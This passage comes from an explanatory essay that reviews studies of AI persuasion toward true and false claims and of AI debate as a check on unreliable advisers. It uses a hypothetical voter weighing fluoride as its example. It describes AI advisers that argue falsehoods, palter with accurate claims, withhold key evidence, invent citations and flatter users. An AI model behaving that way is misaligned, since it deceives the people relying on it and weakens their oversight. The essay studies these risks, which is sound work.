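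None of these studies compared how fast true and false beliefs fade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had the AI argue only against conspiracy theories, and the political studies had no answer key. For ethical reasons, researchers who talk people into falsehoods also normally correct them straight away, so they cannot observe how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise. Liu and colleagues revealed the answers at the end of the quiz, Jones and colleagues gave participants a full list of corrections, and Costello and colleagues followed the case for a conspiracy with a corrective conversation.

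If *S*(T) and *S*(F) are the initial shifts towards true and false claims, and *r*(T) and *r*(F) are the shares of them that survive, the later truth advantage is

*r*(T) × *S*(T) − *r*(F) × *S*(F).

Suppose the shift toward the true answer and the shift toward the false answer both start at 12 points. If 40% of each shift remains, the truth advantage is still zero. If 40% of the shift toward the true answer remains but only 20% of the shift toward the false one does, the advantage becomes 2.4 points.

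Longer reflection could change the results in either direction. Liu and colleagues suggest that persuasion may fade when people later encounter contradictory information, which people with false beliefs may encounter more often. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of research showing that false claims continue to influence people's reasoning even after an explicit retraction. Repetition also makes a claim seem truer, sometimes even to people who know better.

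Ines would return to the subject every evening, so new persuasion would partly replace what had faded. If each session moved her by *S* points and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survived until the next, the total would approach *S*/(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.4, this is about 1.7 times the effect of one session. But if *S* and *r* are the same for true and false claims, repetition increases persuasion equally for both, and the truth advantage stays at zero. It is unknown whether beliefs build up this way. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) lists the gradual effect of repeated, consistent AI answers among the things its experiment could not test.

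### Studies that lasted several weeks

A few recent studies have followed people's use of AI over weeks or longer. In the one most relevant to Ines, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge over a month whether news items, each a headline paired with an image, were real or fake. Participants gave a first judgment and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which could search the web. It tried to correct them if they were wrong and backed them up if they were right. They then judged new items without help.

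With the AI's help, people's accuracy improved by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes. The size of this decline is uncertain because the study had so few participants and each unassisted test included only four new items.

This study came close to measuring how a person's own judgment changes over time, but it did not include a misleading adviser. Before it began, the researchers removed the six items, out of 55, that the AI had classified wrongly. This made *q* in the earlier formula close to 1, so participants could do well just by agreeing with the AI. The study cannot show whether they would have noticed if the AI had started to argue for wrong answers. Their performance without the AI got worse, which suggests that noticing might have been harder in week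 4 than in week 1.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users about trust in three waves. It reports that people came to distinguish between an AI's reliability, its handling of data and the ethics of using it, rather than settling into one general attitude. The paper describes this as calibration, but some answers moved back and forth. The share who considered it cheating to use AI for an academic thesis fell from 66.7% to 38.9%, then rose to 69.6%. Becoming more discriminating about AI in general would help Ines only if she came to trust it more on the points where it was right, and a survey of opinions about AI cannot establish whether that happens.

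*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) invited 139 users of AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance, to use a generic chatbot for four weeks. It asked them every week how they saw the chatbot. Their answers could help explain how attachment to an AI grows, but the study did not measure whether the chatbot moved anyone's beliefs towards the truth.

None of these studies randomly assigned an AI to argue one side or the other for several weeks and then measured what people believed, so they can't show whether the truth advantage grows or shrinks with time.

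### Contradictions and dependence can both build up

Longer reflection could plausibly produce a larger truth advantage, because the more an AI tells Ines, the more chances it has to contradict itself. In the first week, it might assure her that studies have found harm only at much higher doses. In the fourth, arguing for the opposite conclusion, it might cite a study that found harm at her town's dose. Ten claims can be compared in 45 pairs, and a hundred claims in 4,950. True claims cannot contradict one another, so an adviser defending a falsehood should contradict itself more often as it makes more claims.

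This process had almost no chance to work in the quiz and the puzzles, because every conversation was about a new question. Claude's claims about Luther could not contradict its claims about the Beagle. The conspiracy experiments stayed on one subject, but for only one persuasive conversation.

Ines would still have to notice the contradictions, which is hard if the two claims came three weeks apart and she kept no notes. She would also have to interpret them correctly, since an AI can make mistakes while arguing for the right answer. One puzzle used by Jones and colleagues asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. While arguing for the correct answer, the AI repeatedly said Mount Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on the shrunken Earth, when it would be about 0.04 mm. False statements were far more common when the AI argued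 for wrong answers, so a single error is some evidence against a conclusion but does not refute it.

Ines could come to depend on the AI over the same weeks. If she gets used to asking it what a study means, she may become worse at working that out herself, as the participants in the news study seem to have done. She would then be less protected against false arguments while the AI was giving her more material to check.

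Flattery is a related danger. Jones and colleagues found that when the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about two and a half times as high. They did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, praise alone might make Ines easier to persuade of both truths and falsehoods. It would be worse if the AI flattered her by agreeing with her initial leaning. The chance *q* that it argued for the true side would then equal the chance that this leaning was right. If that was one half, six weeks of agreement would make her more confident but no more likely to be right. Models differ in how often they flatter, though. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%.

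Dependence could cancel the benefit of extra time. Suppose a hypothetical person, Ines, is heading for a false conclusion, and in the first session she has a 10% chance of noticing something that makes her reject it. In one version, her chance stays at 10% every session, while in the other, growing dependence cuts it by 15% of its current value after each session.

| Sessions | Chance she has rejected the falsehood, alertness steady | Chance she has rejected it, alertness declining |
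|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 32% |
| 30 | 96% | 49% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

She will almost certainly find the error eventually if she stays alert, but if her alertness declines at this rate, she has about an even chance of never finding it, and nearly all of her chance of finding it comes in the first 30 sessions. Researchers could test which case is more realistic by repeating the unassisted tests that Rani and colleagues used, but with an AI that sometimes argues for the wrong answer.

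## Do paid online participants judge arguments as careful reflectors would?

Ines works on the fluoride question because she has to vote on it and wants to get it right. Most people in the persuasion experiments took part for a fee or as members of a university's student participant pool. Someone who calls them a poor guide to how Ines would judge arguments may mean that they don't resemble the wider population, that they weren't paying attention, or that they lacked the skill or patience of a person who wants to know the answer.

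### Who took part

Liu and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific. Costello and colleagues recruited Americans through CINT Exchange, a marketplace for online survey panels. Between 82% and 88% of these participants were white, and their average age ranged from 47 to 59 across studies. Their politics averaged close to the middle of a scale from liberal to conservative.

Jones and colleagues used psychology undergraduates at one American university for their first three experiments. They switched to Prolific for the fourth because they needed many people online at once to pair for live conversations. The Prolific workers earned $11 for about 40 minutes. Nobody in the four experiments earned more for getting answers right.

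Among the real questions, the researchers included three very easy ones, such as how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". They dropped anyone who got one of these wrong, admitted using outside sources, or averaged less than five seconds per question.

| Experiment | Participants | Number before exclusions | Failed an easy question | Used outside sources | Answered too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
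| 1 | Students | 140 | 14 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Students | 144 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | Students | 486 | 31 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | Prolific workers | 401 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The paid online workers failed the easy check questions less often than the students did (1.5% against 6.5%). They may just have had more practice at spotting such questions, but the result counts against the idea that Prolific workers are unusually careless.

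### Would a national sample have given a different answer?

In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) repeated 27 survey experiments, first run on nationally representative samples, with people who were easy to recruit online. The experiments covered 101,745 individual responses. The results matched closely, although the two kinds of sample differed in obvious ways.

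Coppock and colleagues considered two explanations: effects may vary little from person to person, or they may vary a lot but in ways unrelated to who joins online studies. If effects vary little, the average result roughly applies to Ines, but if they vary a lot, the effect on her could differ from the average even when the online and national averages match perfectly. Coppock and colleagues favour the first explanation for standard survey experiments, with some exceptions.

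Other sources describe this variation differently. *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, responds to a correspondent who had cited the paper as evidence that treatment effects rarely vary. The post argues that all treatment effects vary, so the useful question is by how much. *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes* (2026) cites evidence that effects often differ substantially between groups, settings and periods.

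The truth advantage seems to vary between people. Jones and colleagues found a clear one only among those who were confident in their first answer, and it would be risky to assume that the advantage doesn't vary in other ways.

When effects vary between people, researchers can sometimes correct for an unusual sample. Kennedy and Gelman (2019), in *Know your population and know your model*, recommend multilevel regression and poststratification. A statistical model estimates the effect within each group of people, and the estimates are then averaged, weighted by each group's share of the target population.

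Suppose the truth advantage is 10 points among people who enjoy thinking hard and 2 points among everyone else. If the first group makes up 20% of an online sample but 30% of the nation, correcting the sample to match the nation raises the average advantage from 3.6 points to 4.4. If Ines enjoys thinking hard, both averages are far too low for her. She needs an estimate for people like herself, and even a perfectly representative sample might contain few people who would spend six weeks on fluoride.

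### What careless answers do to the results

Like listeners who don't follow an argument closely, participants who ignore the conversation shrink the measured truth advantage in proportion to their number. If a fifth of participants ignore it, the measured advantage is four fifths of the advantage among the rest. Such carelessness can make a real advantage too small to detect, though it would have to be very common to hide a large one, and it can't turn an advantage for truth into one for falsehood.

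The conspiracy experiments allow a rough check. Assuming every conspiracy theory was false, the measured truth advantage was −1.6 points in Study 1 and +1.0 in Study 2. The table combines the error margins that Costello and colleagues report with different guesses about how many people ignored the AI.

| Share who ignored the conversation | Plausible truth advantage among the rest, Study 1 | Plausible truth advantage among the rest, Study 2 |
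|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 to +0.8 | −1.6 to +3.6 |
| 20% | −5.1 to +1.1 | −2.0 to +4.5 |
| 50% | −8.1 to +1.7 | −3.2 to +7.2 |

Even if half the participants had ignored the AI, the results would be consistent with an advantage among the others of less than two points in Study 1 and up to about seven in Study 2.

Answering at random, another kind of carelessness, would have a different effect. Belief in the chosen theory started at about 55 on average, and participants who then moved the slider at random would average 50. They would seem to have become about five points more sceptical whichever side the AI took. This would make the case against conspiracies look more persuasive than it was and the case for them look less persuasive, biasing the comparison in favour of the truth.

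A participant in a hurry might also agree with whatever the AI says. This would hide a truth advantage better, because it adds equally to persuasion toward right and wrong answers. But Experiment 3 by Jones and colleagues suggests that it was not the main reason people gave in. On the final question, when participants were sure of a right answer, a one-line hint naming the wrong answer persuaded 17% of them, while a conversation persuaded 42%. People who only wanted to be told what to put should have followed the hint about as often as the conversation.

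### Answers from another AI

Online participants can now ask a chatbot for the answers, or have one complete the whole study. Liu and colleagues told participants this was forbidden, following advice from researchers who had studied AI use among online workers. Jones and colleagues asked participants at the end whether they had used outside sources and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Costello and colleagues had an AI system read each person's description of a conspiracy theory and reject any that looked random or machine-written, after which the person got one chance to try again.

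These safeguards rely on people being honest or on machine-written text being recognisable, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed. But on questions with known answers, cheating would probably have produced a truth advantage, because someone who secretly asks a second chatbot for the capital of Australia will accept a true answer from the first chatbot and reject a false one.

The scores also suggest that few students cheated. The AI models that Jones and colleagues used could answer the puzzles correctly when asked directly, so widespread use of a second AI should have produced much higher scores. Participants in Experiment 1 got only 49% right before the conversations, and the best of them got 67%. On the final question, they were 51% accurate before talking to the adviser and 47% accurate afterwards.

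It is harder to say how automated participants would affect the conspiracy results. A program's belief ratings might follow the argument it had just been given, or they might reflect its training, so they could make persuasion look either more or less symmetric.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

Participants differed in how easily the AI could mislead them. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, participants' rates of compliance with Claude's false arguments had a standard deviation of 32 points. Each person heard only about five false arguments, so chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of roughly 24 points. The rest of the spread probably reflects real differences between people, but much of it may come from how many answers they already knew.

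To look for more general traits, Jones and colleagues gave participants in their first three experiments a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, with ten subscales. The clearest predictor was need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thinking. For each standard deviation a person scored above average on it, the AI's success rate was about 3.9 percentage points lower. People who liked advertising and people who seldom thought ahead seemed somewhat easier to persuade, but those links were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits tested.

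This is the closest the experiments come to comparing casual participants with people like Ines, and the difference is small. In Experiment 1, the AI persuaded 79% of participants on the final question. If the 3.9-point figure applied there, the AI would still persuade about 71% of people whose inclination to think hard is two standard deviations above average, which is higher than that of about 97% of participants.

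The figure also averages over true and false claims, because the analysis controlled for whether the AI was right. If the AI argued for true and false claims about equally often, very different patterns of persuasion would give the same average.

| Fall in success with true claims, per standard deviation | Fall in success with false claims, per standard deviation | Change in truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
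| 0 | 7.8 | +7.8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 0 | −7.8 |

The 3.9-point result is consistent with all three rows. In the first, enjoying hard thinking protects people from falsehoods in particular. In the second, it only makes them harder to persuade in general, and in the third, it makes them worse at accepting corrections.

Telling them apart would take a lot of data. In the 677 conversations the researchers pooled to study the truth advantage, the 10-point gap between true and false claims has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If someone split those conversations into a more reflective half and a less reflective half, the difference between the gaps in each half would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Even the pattern in the first row would be barely detectable.

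Participants also filled in the questionnaire after their conversations, and some groups had already learned which answers were right. Someone who had just resisted several bad arguments may have been more willing to say that she enjoys thinking.

### Suspicion of conspiracies and of AI

Costello and colleagues measured traits before the conversation, which avoids the timing problem. Participants rated 15 general statements about secret plots, and their average rating measured conspiracy-mindedness. In all three studies, the AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory were less persuasive, relative to its arguments for one, among people who scored high on this measure.

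This result concerns the difference between the two directions of persuasion, unlike the result on need for cognition. If most of the theories were false, less conspiracy-minded people had a larger truth advantage. This may be because they found stories about secret plots less believable in general, rather than because they were better at judging evidence. That tendency would mislead them about real plots, such as the tobacco companies' cover-up.

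A dislike of conspiracy stories would therefore help Ines if the conspiratorial answer to her question is wrong and hurt her if it is right. Suppose she hears that officials have covered up studies showing harm from fluoride. If she dislikes such stories, she will lean towards "harmless" whatever the studies found, so her conclusion will depend less on the evidence.

Distrusting AI didn't reliably protect people either. Participants' initial trust in AI made no consistent difference to the results across the three studies, and political ideology mattered only in the first. These analyses were exploratory, so they could have missed a modest effect.

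### Would experts do better?

Jones and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own experience in physics, logic and probability. People with more experience were more confident and more often right when they answered alone, but they were not significantly harder to persuade overall. Those with more experience in probability were, if anything, slightly easier to persuade. The researchers suggest that a willingness to think carefully about an argument may protect people better than expertise does.

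That is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that confident people who were right resisted false claims because they knew more. A rating for physics as a whole may poorly predict whether someone knows how a helium balloon behaves in a braking car. Overall resistance may also be the wrong measure of expertise. For example, a novice might accept 80% of the AI's true claims and 80% of its false ones, while an expert accepts 95% and 65%. If the AI argues for true and false claims equally often, both people accept 80% of its claims overall, but the expert has a truth advantage of 30 points and the novice has none.

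The self-ratings couldn't show much about real experts, because only 3% were "advanced", while 19% were "none". The quiz, puzzle and conspiracy experiments did not recruit specialists in the questions or people trained to judge arguments, so they don't show how a toxicologist would respond to a skilled argument for the wrong answer about fluoride.

A direct test could be of moderate size. Suppose an AI could persuade experts of true claims 80% of the time and of false claims 65% of the time. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 270 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Fifty-four experts could each have five conversations, though it would be wise to recruit a few more because one person's conversations are not independent. It would be harder to find questions with known answers that the experts get wrong about half the time. If they got far fewer wrong,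 the AI would have too few chances to persuade them of something true.

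## What changes when people can check sources or hear the other side?

Liu et al. and Jones et al. barred participants from using outside sources, so each person heard one advocate on each question and could check its claims only against memory and common sense. The ban made sense in a study of persuasion, because a search engine can settle most trivia questions in seconds, but Ines would use outside sources every evening.

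Of the features the experiments lack, access to other sources seems most likely to affect true and false persuasion differently. More money or patience may only make people harder to persuade of anything, but looking something up tests the evidence itself. If the AI cites a study, Ines will probably find it if it is real and won't if the AI invented it.

### How often would a false case fail a check?

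In the puzzle experiments, 94% of the conversations in which the AI argued for a wrong answer contained false statements, compared with 7% of those in which it argued for the right one. Anyone who checked every statement and found a false one could have gone from even odds to 93% confidence that the AI was arguing for a wrong answer.

Checking would have revealed less in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, where the AI made about 40 factual claims per conversation. If a claim fails a check when its accuracy score is below 40 out of 100, someone who checks randomly chosen claims from Study 1 has the following chances of finding at least one that fails.

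| Claims checked | Case for a conspiracy | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

A person who rejected the AI's whole case at the first claim that failed a check would, after ten checks, also reject most of the cases against conspiracy theories. She would do better to count the failures and give very little weight to the passes. If the conspiracy theories are false, a failed claim doubles the odds that the AI is arguing for the wrong side. A claim that passes moves even odds only to about 9:8 that it is arguing for the right side.

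Most of the AI's claims for conspiracies would have passed a check, and the AI could persuade people using mostly accurate claims. In the most accurate quarter of Study 1's pro-conspiracy conversations, belief still rose by 13.4 points, almost the same as the overall average of 13.7. Checking claims one at a time won't show Ines what the AI has left out, so it protects her only weakly against paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

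### A correction straight after the deception

Participants in the conspiracy experiments heard the other side after an AI had argued for a conspiracy and they had rated their belief again. The researchers then told them that the AI might have misled them, and made sure they understood. After that, a second AI, which had a transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions, rebutted the false claims in detail.

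This correction lowered belief by 17.7 points in Study 1, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 14.6 points in Study 2, leaving it 3.2 points below. These figures don't quite match the average rises of 13.7 and 11.9 points, probably because the two sets come from separate analyses. False beliefs that an AI has just planted are evidently not hard to remove under these conditions.

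The conditions were unusually favourable, though. The researchers had told participants which of the two AIs to trust, so people did not have to judge this from the arguments. The correction also came within minutes, before anyone could draw further conclusions from the false belief or repeat it to a friend.

More importantly for the truth advantage, the researchers tested the correction in only one direction. They never told people who had heard the case against a conspiracy that an AI had deceived them, and never had a second AI "correct" their new scepticism. There are obvious ethical reasons not to do this, but if such a conversation had raised belief in the conspiracy by 17 points, the result would mean only that people side with whoever speaks last.

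Study 1 suggests that the first speaker also matters. People who heard only the case against a conspiracy ended up 12.1 points below their starting belief, while those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended up 5.8 points below. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it may reflect how the AI that gave the correction was instructed, which was to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the theory as a whole.

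### Twenty minutes of searching

A more natural test lets people look things up for themselves. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), 106 British freelancers did this for 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. Participants gave their own estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then searched online for about 20 minutes without other AI systems. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75%.

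This setup is closer to Ines's evenings than a quiz is. Participants had time, recorded their screens while they worked and earned $17.50 a question. For one question, they had to choose which of two Lojban sentences meant that someone at a funeral could do nothing but cry. The sentences differed by a single word, so participants could try to find the answer in a dictionary.

After searching, participants given only GPT-4's answer got 74% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer it gave. Searching also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later group offered $15 for each correct answer.

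Searching may well have favoured the truth, but too weakly to turn most people against a wrong answer they had already read. By the end, people had moved towards GPT-4's answer more when it was right than when it was wrong. Among those who had only its answer, the odds they gave it grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right. This comparison runs from the first estimate to the last, so some of the difference may have arisen when people read GPT-4's explanation, before they searched.

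Another of the study's results looks more impressive than it is. Between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research, people roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so people could have achieved this without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If searching multiplied the odds on GPT-4's answer by some factor *k* every time, the average change in the log-odds of the correct answer would be

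0.75 × log *k* − 0.25 × log *k* = 0.5 × log *k*.

A *k* of about 4.7 would produce the observed doubling, even if every search was just a hunt for agreement.

Recchia and colleagues suspect something like this happened, and that people grew more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. That would be an easy mistake to make, because an AI can offer many accurate claims in support of a wrong conclusion. Ines might confirm that a study exists, measured children's test scores and appeared in a good journal, and feel surer of the AI's conclusion after each check, though the study may concern a dose far above her town's.

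Ten other people answered the same questions using only search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in that group, and two scored only 50% and 58%. With ten people, the average could easily be off by seven points, but the difference in spread suggests that seeing GPT-4's answers moved both good and bad searchers towards GPT-4's level of accuracy, which helps bad searchers but may hurt good ones.

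Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help. People who had it got 73% right overall, and in the first group of participants they did slightly worse than those without it. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to put a non-expert on the right track. These questions weren't meant to hide anything, so an AI designed to hide something could presumably suggest worse ones.

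In this study, GPT-4 gave the answer it thought correct, so the results can't show what searching does when the AI is assigned a side at random. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning both the AI's side and whether people may search. Suppose that without searching, an AI wins over 81% of people who disagree with it when it argues for true claims and 71% when it argues for false ones, and that letting people search lowers these figures to 76% and 51%. The advantage of arguing for true claims would then grow from 10 to 25 percentage points. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,100 conversations with people who first disagreed to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

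### What should happen when two AIs disagree?

Ines could also ask for the opposing case, but if persuasion is symmetric, this might help little. In the quiz, Claude raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.69 when it argued for the right answer and lowered them by 0.65 when it argued for a wrong one. If a quiz taker heard both sides and the effects simply added up, accuracy would go from 70.2% to about 71%. Hearing both sides would roughly cancel the harm from a dishonest adviser and the benefit of an honest one.

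Debate can do better than that only if each side's arguments change how people respond to the other's. Irving and colleagues' proposal relied on this, but we need experiments to find out whether it happens with human judges.

In several early reading comprehension experiments, the debaters could read a story, but the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it without reading it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debates with conversations in which a single adviser argued for one answer. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a single human adviser. With AI, they were right 78% of the time with debaters and 80% with a single adviser, which is no real difference. The AI debaters quoted much less from the story than the human debaters did, and about a third of what they quoted had already been quoted.

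*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result with stronger AI debaters. Its 21 human judges were trained before they read three-round debates about science-fiction stories. Debates and conversations with a single adviser had the same total word limit, so debate could not do better just by giving judges more to read. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time with a single adviser, who argued for the right and wrong answers equally often. People who saw only the question were right 60% of the time.

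When judges with a single adviser chose the wrong answer, the most common reason, present in 74% of cases, was that they couldn't get the adviser to reveal the key evidence against its answer. Judges could ask for contrary evidence, but an adviser that was hiding some would give the same reply as one that had none. An opponent solves this problem by quoting the passage that contains the evidence. Most errors in debates involved an honest side that had chosen its quotations badly.

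Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. This suggests that the benefit of debate came mainly from each debater having an opponent, rather than from the judges' own questions.

In the same experiments, Khan and colleagues made the AIs more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. When the judges were AI models, this made their answers more accurate after a debate but less accurate after hearing a single adviser. As AI systems get more persuasive, they may therefore make people less accurate when they hear only one side and more accurate when they hear both.

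*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned side on every task. However, the judges were weaker AI models rather than people, so the result is better evidence about supervising AI automatically than about how Ines would respond.

### Quotations the judge could trust

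Unlike the quiz, the story experiments also included a check on quotations. When a debater or adviser in Khan and colleagues' study quoted the story, a program compared the quotation with the text and marked it as verified if it matched exactly. The judges, who could not read the story, knew to trust only verified quotations and could be sure that those appeared in it.

Checking sources seems to have helped even without an opponent. A single AI that argued for the right answer half the time raised accuracy from 60% to 78%. Since only half of its advice was honest, an 18-point rise means that honest advice raised accuracy by 36 percentage points more than dishonest advice lowered it. In the quiz with Claude, honest advice raised accuracy by about 3 points less than dishonest advice lowered it.

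Some of that difference must come from other things, since the judges were experienced and the 60% figure comes from a separate set of questions. But Khan and colleagues also tested the quotations directly, using AI judges. Without quotations, accuracy fell both in debates and with a single adviser, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher when the judges saw only the quotations than when they saw quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the wrong answer more than the right one.

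If human judges respond the same way, Ines should want the AI to show her the relevant passages from the studies and say less about them, though she would still have to worry about which passages it picked.

Khan and colleagues write that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. They also leave open whether the method would work when there is much more evidence than a short story contains, such as in a debate that quotes the scientific literature. Ines is in that situation, since a fluoride debate could contain only genuine quotations and the answer could still depend on which of many studies deserve the most weight.

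### Debating disputed claims about COVID-19

People already had plenty of opinions about the pandemic, whereas they have none about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Scientific papers had already settled whether each claim was true. GPT-4o acted either as a single adviser assigned a random side or as both sides of a debate, and could cite reference sources in either role. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes.

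| Participants | One adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

The test with a single adviser is in effect another bidirectional persuasion experiment, and its effects were close to symmetric in percentage points. Accuracy rose by about 22 points when the adviser was right and fell by about 23 when it was wrong (calculated from the reported results). As in the quiz, most people started out right, so whether the effects look symmetric depends on the measure. Among people who initially disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 75% when it was right and 51% when it was wrong.

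Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues report that its lead over a single adviser was much larger for the mainstream group (15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics). The difference arose because the single adviser did the mainstream group more harm.

The detailed results show an uneven effect, as a truth advantage requires. The next table gives the shares of people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one and from a wrong answer to a right one, by initial confidence.

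| Starting confidence | Right to wrong, one adviser | Right to wrong, debate | Wrong to right, one adviser | Wrong to right, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 41% | 12% | 54% | 62% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 36% | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| Strong (over 70%) | 27% | 13% | 42% | 33% |

Debate greatly reduced harmful changes at every level of confidence. The differences in helpful changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. This suggests that hearing both sides didn't simply make people stubborn, which should have made both kinds of change rarer.

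The top row is the most encouraging for Ines. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, unsure people followed false arguments about as readily as true ones, but here they gained the most from hearing an opponent. Judging from the percentages, the row includes only about 60 debates and 55 sessions with a single adviser. All these figures are also less certain than they would be if each session had involved a different person, because the study's 896 sessions came from only 68 people.

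The seven-point improvement was also modest. It was far smaller than the gain in the story experiments, and three in ten answers were still wrong after a debate. The AIs cited sources, but the judges in the story experiments had a firmer check, because a program verified each quotation. The studies differ in too many other ways to say how much this difference mattered.

### Asking one AI for both sides

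Ines has no debating system at home, but she can easily ask her AI for the best case on each side before she discusses the question with it. Recchia and colleagues tried this in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5, using questions similar to those in their search study. Half the participants read an argument for each answer before starting a free conversation. Nobody was supposed to use outside sources.

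People who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others. The researchers found no clear overall benefit. The AI alone would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people who read both arguments were more accurate than the others when the AI's own answer was wrong.

Reading both sides made people less inclined to follow the AI. Those who did so multiplied the odds on its preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for those who didn't. It is less clear that reading both sides helped people judge when to follow the AI. The researchers had predicted that it would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right and wrong answers, but found no good evidence of this. Someone who simply defers less will do better when the AI is wrong, but should do worse when it is right. The researchers didn't find that people did worse when the AI was right, which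 is mildly hopeful.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the AI had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20, the AI had switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, people had caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from different questions, or both. They warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against an AI that was good at deceiving people or consistently mistaken.

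### When the sources repeat the AI

Checking a claim helps only if the source could have contradicted it. If Ines looks up a claim and finds a page written with the same AI, or with another trained on the same material, she learns very little when it agrees.

Suppose she starts with even odds that the AI is right. An independent source agrees with the AI 80% of the time when the AI is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, but some share of the sources just repeat whatever the AI says. With these invented numbers, checking one source gives the following results.

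| Sources that repeat the AI | Chance the AI is right if the source agrees | Chance it is right if the source disagrees | Chance that a check exposes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Half | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Nine in ten | 52% | 20% | 8% |

As more sources repeat the AI, their agreement with it becomes nearly useless as evidence, and disagreement, though just as informative as before, becomes rare. A person who doesn't know that the sources are copies will still treat each one as a confirmation, and ten of them could make her almost certain of a falsehood. The freelancers became more confident in wrong answers even though nobody had arranged for their sources to repeat the AI.

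Ines can defend herself to some extent by checking material that predates the AI, or by asking someone who took measurements. The water company's dosing records don't depend on a chatbot's answer about the dose. Neither do older studies or their data, though she may need help reading them, and the AI is the most convenient source of help.

Two AI debaters can have the same problem. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o argued both sides, so both could repeat any mistake it had learned. An honest debater can't expose an error that it shares. If the AIs arguing "harmless" and "harmful" have both learned the wrong dose for a famous study, Ines will hear a lively debate in which neither corrects it.

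### When there is nothing to look up

Other questions have too little evidence for any check to help. Using the internet freely would have helped very few people forecast the S&P 500 in the quiz, because they would mostly have found more opinions.

On the question of consent, Ines can look up what other towns decided and how many residents object, but she can't look up how much their objection should count. An AI that argues for leaving the water alone and its opponent can both quote philosophers accurately, so checking the quotations would show only that the philosophers wrote them.

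Hearing both sides could still help Ines here. With one adviser, her conclusion may depend on which side the adviser happened to take. If she always hears both sides, chance no longer determines which arguments she hears. It may still determine which she hears first, and one side may have the better advocate. Two opposed AIs could also share an assumption they should have questioned. For instance, both might assume that the town must either add fluoride to everyone's water or do nothing, when it could offer free fluoride toothpaste instead.

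## Does it matter that the AI was told which side to argue?

In the bidirectional experiments, the AI argued for a randomly assigned side. When Ines asks her AI about fluoride, the side it takes will instead depend on what it learned about fluoride, how its developer trained it to treat users, and any instructions from the company that runs it.

Suppose that the AI, asked neutrally, would pick the true side of a question with probability *k*, and that it argues for the side it would pick with probability *h*. The chance that it argues for the true side is then

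*q* = *k* × *h* + (1 − *k*) × (1 − *h*).

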